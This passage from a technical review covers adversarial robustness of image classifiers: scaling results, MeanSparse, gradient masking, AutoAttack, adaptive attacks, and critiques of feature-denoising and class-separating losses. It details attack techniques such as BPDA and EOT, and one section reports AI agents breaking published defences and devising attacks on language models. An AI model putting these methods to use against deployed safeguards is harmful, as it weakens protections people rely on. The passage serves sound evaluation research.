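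By this measure, the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 at 70.7%, was too large for its training budget. A WRN-82-8 with less than a third as many weights reached 71.6% with the same amount of training computation. The team's largest run, a WRN-94-16 that processed 500 million images, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. One in eight of its training images was real. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%, although the generators had learned from CIFAR-10.

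The formula counts weights without distinguishing depth from width, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of extra layers.

The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90% with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their WRN-94-16 took a little over 10²¹. The forecast extends the curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond that model, so the exact ceiling is much less certain than the slow growth at present budgets. The forecast also assumes the same kind of network and training method, so a more efficient method could change it.

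According to both studies, computation alone adds little robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues' curve would eventually pass 100%, so it can describe only the range they tested. They reused the same million generated images, while Bartoldson and colleagues kept supplying new ones. This probably explains part of the gap of almost 14 points between their best results.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

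A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what an image shows. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and often blurred, and shifting every pixel value by 8/255 can make a horse look like another animal while the correct label in the benchmark is still "horse".

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals, and on average they were 25 points less accurate on the attacked versions.

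The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Other invalid images showed no clear object.

| Images counted | WRN-94-16 | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.5% | 96.5% |

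Human accuracy of 90.5% is close to the predicted ceiling, but this is weak evidence for the ceiling. The calculation assumes people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. The attack was also designed to fool this network, and attacking a different network would produce different images. An attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

The existence of invalid images is better supported, although labels from three people on one team cannot give a precise count. These images explain only part of the remaining error, because even without them the network misclassified about a fifth of the images. People could still recognise most of those it got wrong.

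### The current record

The most robust CIFAR-10 model is the same WRN-94-16 with an extra operation, MeanSparse, before each activation function. Amini and colleagues left the trained weights unchanged. They passed the training images through the network once to find the mean μ and standard deviation s of each channel. The operation then replaces a value a with

- μ, if |a − μ| ≤ αs
- a itself, otherwise.

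They reason that small variations around the mean are very common and so carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit them. The setting α controls how much variation the operation removes. In one wide residual network, robust accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.7% at α = 0.25 but fell to 72.4% at α = 0.5, where the operation also removed useful information.

On the WRN-94-16, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. But it depends on adversarial training. A ResNet-18 trained without it still had almost no accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 when MeanSparse was added.

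This result dates from 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel still listed it first among 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. The newest model on the leaderboard was also from 2024, and no later paper appears to report a higher score at this budget.

There is some doubt about the last 1.6 points because, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, MeanSparse causes a form of gradient masking. Within the range it flattens, the output is constant and the gradient is zero. They therefore ran two further tests on a ResNet-18 with α = 0.2. MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. Under an adaptive attack they designed to favour perturbations MeanSparse would not block, accuracy was 53.6% with MeanSparse and 51.6% without it.

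Both tests suggest that the gain is at least partly real, but neither used the record network. The adaptive attack also did not replace the flat operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, which is a common way around this kind of masking. The 73.7% figure without MeanSparse is therefore a safer estimate of what scale has achieved.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models often omit the accuracy of a comparable undefended model. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average, followed by the scores of the most robust model in each group. In all four groups, that model uses MeanSparse.

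| Dataset and budget | Models | Loss against the best undefended model | Loss against the same architecture | Most robust model: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

The comparison with the best undefended model overstates the cost of adversarial training, because that model may have a better architecture or more training data. Comparing models of the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found an exact architecture match for only 90 of the 186 models.

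The WRN-94-16 has no exact undefended counterpart. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended CIFAR-10 model and 2.4 points below that of an undefended WRN-28-10, which has about a tenth as many weights. The 2.4-point gap means an error rate of 6.4% instead of 4.0%, or 60% more mistakes on ordinary images.

Scale has nevertheless improved clean and robust accuracy together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7% on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. The loss of clean accuracy is much further from being solved on CIFAR-100, where even the ten most robust models average 21 points below the best undefended model on clean images.

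### A geometric explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason why networks remain vulnerable after so much scaling. They studied what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class: the set of all possible inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%. To sample this set for the class "cat", for example, they

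1. generate an image of random noise, with each value between 0 and 1
2. change the image in the direction that most increases the network's probability for "cat"
3. clip any values that have left the permitted range
4. repeat the last two steps until the probability passes 90%.

They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

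(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This ratio equals k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. For an undefended WRN-28-10, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. The paper's opening comparison of 3,060 with 20 takes one number from each measure, but the difference is very large on both.

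Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spreading in almost every direction comes close to every point in the space. If the inputs a network confidently calls cats formed such a set, any photograph of a dog would have one of them nearby. In their simplified model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size, so it falls as d rises.

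A test of this idea used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 73.7%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise was further from those sets. The same pattern held on ImageNet. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the sets still had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real images. Most samples looked like noise, but for a few classes the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

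The correlation is clear, but it does not establish that high dimension causes adversarial examples. The sampling method may produce much of the correlation. The samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. An undefended network becomes confident after only a slight change to the noise, so its samples stay almost as varied. A robust network becomes confident only after a larger change, which gives its samples more structure in common. Low dimension could then be a result of robustness rather than a cause of it.

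Confidence above the 90% threshold is also normal for ordinary networks but exceptional for robust ones. Ordinary networks often assign more than 95% probability to the correct class of a test image, whereas robust networks typically assign 60 to 70%.

The distances are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. For the lowest-dimensional sets, the squared distance from noise was about 600, and Salvatore and colleagues found only slightly smaller distances when they started from real images. A perturbation of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, yet AutoAttack defeats the best networks on about a quarter of test images. An attacker only has to make a wrong class score highest, which can happen far from any input that the network assigns to that class with 90% confidence.

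The 18 networks also differed in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both robustness and dimension. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty on the dimension of these sets and compare their accuracy under strong attacks.

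## How defences are tested and why tests mislead

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example. Small samples also add sampling error, about 1.5 percentage points for a model with 30% accuracy on 1,000 images.

A test with several attacks should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two attacks may each fool the network on half the images but together fool it on all of them, and reporting only the best single attack's result would then overstate the network's robustness.

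### Ten attack steps and two thousand

A test can mislead just because its attack takes too few steps. One example is the testing of adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018. Xie and Yuille, who tried it in their experiments with mixed batches, got much better results than the original paper had. To find out why, they re-ran it on ImageNet with the original settings and then changed the settings one at a time. They again attacked with random-target PGD and a budget of 16/255.

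| Network | Attack used in training | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, original settings | 10 steps | 38.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-101, altered settings | 10 steps | 50.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 steps | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 steps | 48.8% | 23.0% |

Both ResNet-101 models have almost no robustness, and the altered settings made matters slightly worse. In the ten-step results alone, however, the original method appears to protect more than a third of the images, the altered settings appear to add 12 points, and the altered ResNet-101 looks slightly better than the ResNet-152 in the last row. The rise from 38.1% to 48.8% might also suggest that depth helped. But a ResNet-152 trained against ten steps also collapses under the longer attack, so nearly all the real gain came from the stronger attack in training.

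Even 23.0% may be too high, because accuracy was still falling as Xie and Yuille added steps. Their network with group normalisation lost only half a point between 500 and 2,000 steps. Such a plateau suggests that the attack has converged, but a different attack may still reduce accuracy further.

### Gradient masking

Extra attack steps help little if the gradients don't point towards an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this and a way to get around each.

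Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some operation in the defence is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes only in jumps as the pixel value rises, so its derivative is undefined at the jumps and zero everywhere else. The designers combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

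If a layer fⁱ has no useful derivative, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker chooses a smooth function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x) and uses its derivative in place of fⁱ's when computing the gradient on the backward pass. The forward pass still uses the real network, including fⁱ. If the layer cleans an image without changing it much, g(x) = x is often good enough. Because g is an approximation, the gradients are slightly wrong and the attack may need more steps.

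Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each of its jumps with a ramp. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust because its designers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened.

Randomised defences cause a different problem, since the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. One such defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off a random selection of neurons in each layer. Its designers tested it only with a single gradient step. The answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over k random draws t₁, …, tₖ of the defence:

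∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)).

With k = 10, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the pruned network to 0% at 0.031.

Vanishing or exploding gradients typically occur when a defence runs an optimisation loop before it classifies the image. The loop's steps act like the layers of an extremely deep network, so the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit as it passes back through them. An attacker can use BPDA to bypass the loop, or can write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and search over z instead. A very deep classifier does not necessarily have this problem, because shortcuts that carry gradients back during training also do so during an attack.

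Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

### Warning signs

Five results suggest that a defence is masking its gradients:

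- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. Transferred examples reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
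- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

One defence combined many classifiers through an error-correcting code and reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The designers still presented the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues traced the overestimate to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and improving the attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

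The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack guards against some of these failures by combining attacks that fail for different reasons. Its first component, Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

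Auto-PGD first uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With logits zᵢ, probabilities pᵢ and correct class y, the gradient of this loss is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0. The gradient can then become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would have this effect without changing any prediction.

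The second component therefore runs Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking causes the others to fail.

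Croce and Hein measured what each component contributes. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump.

| Defended network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
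|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Network with vanishing cross-entropy gradients, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same accuracy, and the combination adds little. In the third row, changing only the loss lowers the measured accuracy by 38 points. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB finds no adversarial examples, while the random search beats every gradient-based attack. Across 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13.

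The RobustBench leaderboard only accepts models that suit AutoAttack. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, make predictions without randomness, and classify without running an optimisation loop. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard can record the lower accuracy. The entry rules do not exclude all masking, since they admit MeanSparse.

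### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed around the defence it targets. Tramèr and colleagues first read the defence's paper and code to find the components most likely to determine the outcome. They then write a loss that rises only when the attack comes closer to success, choose a method to maximise it, and study the failures. They start with plain gradient descent and add complexity only when simpler methods fail.

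This procedure circumvented all thirteen defences it was tried on. They had been published at leading conferences, and nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. No single attack would have worked against every defence, but the tools used were already well known.

One defence, which trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, was first tested with an attack that took too few steps, each of them too small. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% at a budget of 0.01, a third of the usual one. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 20%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack reduced accuracy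 to 0%.

Another defence, which gave each class its own detector for rejecting suspicious images, seemed more robust than it was because its designers tested it with a badly chosen loss. They tried to raise the scores of wrong-class detectors in general, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the network predicts, so raising the other scores wasted perturbation budget. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

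Adaptive attacks can also find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps in the network's loss. This cut accuracy to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack left 18.5% on a network of this kind. Both results are far below the roughly 50% that the designers claimed.

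### Measuring the whole robustness curve

AutoAttack gives the robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) instead combines attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. If d(x) is the smallest perturbation size that any of these attacks finds for image x, the robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. One set of runs therefore estimates robust accuracy at every budget.

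Scionis and colleagues measure the computation a test uses by counting forward and backward passes, which they call queries. Starting with no attacks, their program repeatedly adds whichever extra queries improve the estimate most per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They chose the attack combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

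| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean reduction in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

These results are for 12,000 queries at the standard perturbation budgets. The ℓ2 improvement matters most. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble. AutoAttack is still slightly stronger on ℓ∞ scores, the most common in the literature, even though it used at most about 6,700 queries on these models.

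The curves also show that rankings depend on the budget. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places as the budget changed. Scionis and colleagues therefore rank defences by the area under the whole curve, relative to the best result that any model in their pool achieves on each image. This avoids choosing a single budget, but makes each score depend on the other models in the pool. The score also gives weight to large budgets, where a perturbation may change what the image shows.

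All the attacks in the ensemble use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded against one such defence, k-winners-take-all. The ensemble is a useful addition to AutoAttack, especially for ℓ2, but does not replace it.

### AI agents that attack defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could test every defence comprehensively. They were referring to fixed procedures such as AutoAttack, whereas an AI agent can read a paper, inspect the code and revise its attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do this by giving each agent a defence's paper and code and asking it to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence.

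The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing robustness. While assembling it, Carlini and colleagues could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 suitable papers with public code, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The other defences may still work, but the claims made for them are hard to check.

In the first results, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the published implementations. The best agent on the published implementations broke 21% of them. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined. Current models are much more capable than these 2025 models. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report that an agent went beyond applying known attacks and devised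 algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods in tests on language models.

When an agent breaks a defence in a benchmark, this does not always refute the original paper, because the benchmark may use a simplified version of the defence or poor settings. An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness, particularly when the same agent also fails on defences that people have already broken.

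### What a passed test leaves open

Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A standard test therefore becomes less informative once designers develop their defences against it. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors, because they may reject an image instead of classifying it.

Further checks can make a large overestimate of robustness less likely. After attacking the class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and used ten random restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. They thought a much lower accuracy was unlikely but could not rule it out.

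Only a proof can provide a lower limit on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy on the test set lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Most adversarially trained networks have no useful proven lower limit.

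## Defensive layers and losses inside the network

Some defenses try to stop a perturbation after it has entered the network, either with layers that clean up the internal features or with training losses that keep the features of different classes apart. In strong tests, these methods have improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks by at most a few percentage points. Networks that used them without adversarial training lost most or all of their reported robustness.

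### Feature denoising

A feature map is one channel of a layer's output, laid out as a grid of positions over the image. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared the feature maps of clean and attacked images in a ResNet-50. The strong values lay mostly over the object in clean images but also appeared across the background in attacked ones. Xie and colleagues treated these background values as noise and designed a block to remove it, but found no good way to measure the noise and compare it between networks.

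Their best block uses non-local means, an older method for cleaning up photographs. It replaces the features xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d) / Σₖ exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xₖ)/√d).

Here θ and φ are learned linear maps and d is the number of channels. Positions with similar features get large weights, so the block averages a patch of sky, for example, mainly with other patches of sky. This averaging tends to cancel out isolated disturbances. In transformers, the same calculation is called self-attention. Averaging can also erase useful detail, so a 1 × 1 convolution reweights the result and a shortcut adds it to the block's input.

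Xie and colleagues put four of these blocks in a ResNet-152, one at the end of each stage. They trained the whole network on ImageNet against 30-step random-target PGD with a budget of 16/255, and tested it with the same kind of attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

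Higher accuracy on clean images can explain more than half of the 3.4-point gain under PGD-2000. Under attack, the plain network still correctly classified about 63% of the images it had classified correctly without the attack. At that rate, the rise in clean accuracy alone would have added 1.9 points.

The extra weights explain little of the gain. Blocks with a simple mean or median filter did better than four ordinary residual blocks. They also did better than blocks containing only the 1 × 1 convolution, which added just as many weights. However, removing the convolution cut accuracy under PGD-100 from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the shortcut the network did not train.

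Xie and Yuille later got almost the same benefit from a much simpler change, their late adjustment to batch normalisation.

Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for networks trained only on clean images, so their experiments give no evidence that denoising protects a network by itself. On clean images, these networks reached 79.1% accuracy with denoising and 78.9% without.

The denoising blocks also helped against black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues tested networks on the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, with perturbations of up to 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 43.1% for the plain ResNet-152, 46.4% with four denoising blocks and 49.5% with one after every residual block. A related network won the 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks, about ten points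 ahead of the runner-up. But under white-box PGD-100 its accuracy was 40.4%, lower than that of the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) independently tested denoising against untargeted attacks and found no clear benefit. At 16/255, the published network with denoising kept 7.5% accuracy, and the one without it kept 6.3%. Two networks retrained at 4/255 with a smooth activation function scored 38.9% with denoising and 39.7% without. Each score comes from 1,000 images, so differences of about one point could easily be due to chance.

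### Losses that separate the classes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that attacks succeed because the features of different classes lie too close together. They gave each class c a learned centre w_c in feature space and added a loss to the usual cross-entropy. For an image with features f and correct class y among k classes, the added loss is

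‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{c≠y} ( ‖f − w_c‖ + ‖w_y − w_c‖ ).

Minimising the first term pulls the features towards their own class's centre. The other terms are subtracted, so minimising the loss pushes the features away from the other centres and the centres away from one another. Small side branches apply the same loss at several depths of a ResNet-110.

Mustafa and colleagues correctly argue that no attack within the budget can succeed if the classes are far enough apart in feature space compared with the size of the regions an attacker can reach from each image. But the loss does not limit the size of these regions. Multiplying all the features and centres by ten moves the classes ten times further apart and, if the loss is already negative, makes it ten times as negative. It also makes every reachable region ten times wider, so the same attacks still work.

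Mustafa and colleagues reported 46.7% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, and said that the defence did not mask gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published ResNet-110 at 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.28%. Auto-PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss alone reduced it to 8.2%. The original figure for this network was 32.3%, so it was probably not the adversarially trained version that scored 46.7%. The test shows that Mustafa and colleagues' loss fails as a defence on its own, but the result may not apply when the loss is combined with adversarial training.

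Croce and Hein tested a similar loss, by Pang and colleagues (2020), with and without adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a ResNet-110's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-32 kept 43.5%, against a reported 55.0%. An ordinary test can badly overestimate the robustness of this kind of defence. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the ResNet-110's accuracy at 89.5%, but the same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the class scores reduced it to zero.

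### A layer and a loss for very deep networks

Hassanin and colleagues propose combining a loss of this kind with extra layers to address a problem with deeper networks. When they trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 against 10-step PGD, the deeper networks ended up with a higher loss.

Their defensive feature layer gives the classifier direct access to the earlier stages. If F₁, …, F_m are the outputs of the network's m stages, it works as follows:

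1. A deconvolution block D processes the output of each stage except the last.
2. Max pooling shrinks the results to the size of F_m.
3. The network joins them to F_m as additional channels, giving F = [F_m, D(F₁), …, D(F_{m−1})], and classifies the image from F.

A deconvolution usually enlarges a feature map, and Hassanin and colleagues intend these blocks to restore image detail while neutralising the perturbation. However, their blocks use 1 × 1 kernels, which combine the channels only at a single position and so cannot average out noise across neighbouring positions as non-local means does. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, blocks with only a 1 × 1 convolution were less robust than every kind of denoising block. Hassanin and colleagues also mention that the new connections give the training signal a short path back to the early stages, and the layer may help for that reason.

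The second component is the polarised contrastive loss. As printed, the full training loss for one image is

L = L_CE + ‖f − w_y‖ + (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{c≠y} ( ‖f − w_c‖ + arccos(w_y · w_c) ),

where L_CE is the cross-entropy and the arccosine gives the angle between two class centres of length one. Hassanin and colleagues say that the terms in the sum should be maximised, so that features move away from the wrong centres and the centres move apart. But training minimises L, and these terms have a plus sign. Minimising them does the opposite: it pulls the features towards the wrong centres and the centres towards one another. Mustafa and colleagues subtract the corresponding distances. The plus sign may be only a printing error, in which case the experiments used a different loss from the published one. Anyone who implements the published formula will get a loss that works against its stated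 purpose.

### Checking the reported robustness

The main results are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255.

| Training | Network | FGSM | PGD-10 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | With layer and loss | 43.9% | 38.7% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial | Plain ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
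| Adversarial | With layer only | 90.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Adversarial | With loss only | 90.6% | 70.5% | 58.2% |
| Adversarial | With layer and loss | 91.8% | 74.5% | 61.3% |

The adversarially trained baseline is clearly broken. It scored lower than the undefended network under all three attacks, whereas adversarial training normally raises robust accuracy substantially. Croce and Hein tested another adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 8/255, and it kept 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. On MNIST, the baseline scored 57.2% under PGD-10 at a budget of 0.3, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 88.5% under the much stronger AutoAttack. The comparison may show that the new components rescue a training run that otherwise fails, but it cannot show that they improve on adversarial training that works.

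The full defence's scores are also hard to believe. Its 74.5% accuracy would almost equal the current record of 75.3%, although Hassanin and colleagues trained only a ResNet-50, for 100 epochs and without generated images. Its 91.8% under FGSM is higher than the 87.0% that Croce and Hein's ResNet-50 scored on clean images. Hassanin and colleagues trained with all three attacks but do not say whether one network produced all three scores. If the network tested with FGSM was also trained on FGSM, it might have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, a known failure of one-step training.

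Two comparisons suggest gradient masking or a weak attack. Without adversarial training, the defended network resisted the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack more often than single-step FGSM. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 13 points lower under Carlini-Wagner than under PGD-10. If the Carlini-Wagner perturbations stayed within PGD-10's budget, PGD-10 missed many adversarial examples and the true robust accuracy is at most 61.3%. The paper gives a penalty weight for Carlini-Wagner but no clear limit on its perturbations, so it is uncertain whether they did.

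All of these figures come from the designers' own tests, and the designers report neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. A ten-step PGD attack can greatly overstate robustness, as it did for adversarial logit pairing. The tables also omit clean accuracy, so a reader cannot tell how many ordinary images the defended network gets wrong. A convincing re-test would need AutoAttack, clean accuracy and a properly trained baseline. It would also need an attack that directly targets the class centres, which are meant to keep the classes apart.

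Hassanin and colleagues conclude that the defensive feature layer "improves the accuracy by 7.1%". Accuracy is 60.5% in one network and 64.8% in the other, so 7.1% is the relative increase and the absolute increase is 4.3 percentage points. The two networks differ in depth and both contain the layer, so the difference measures the benefit of depth when the layer is present, not the benefit of the layer.

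### Whether depth makes adversarial training harder

Most other evidence conflicts with the claim that deeper networks train worse under attack. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found that robust accuracy kept rising with depth up to a ResNet-638. Xie and colleagues' plain networks also improved with depth, from 49.7% accuracy under PGD-10 for ResNet-101 to 52.5% for ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues got their best results from the deepest networks in their grid.

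The claim also depends on only three networks, which differ in block type as well as depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use residual blocks with two 3 × 3 convolutions, but ResNet-50 uses bottleneck blocks. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that bottleneck blocks were less robust than two-convolution blocks in small networks but more robust in large ones. The different blocks could therefore explain some of ResNet-50's disadvantage.

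Vanishing gradients, which Hassanin and colleagues blame, are an unlikely cause in a residual network, because shortcuts prevent them in Kumano and colleagues' analysis.

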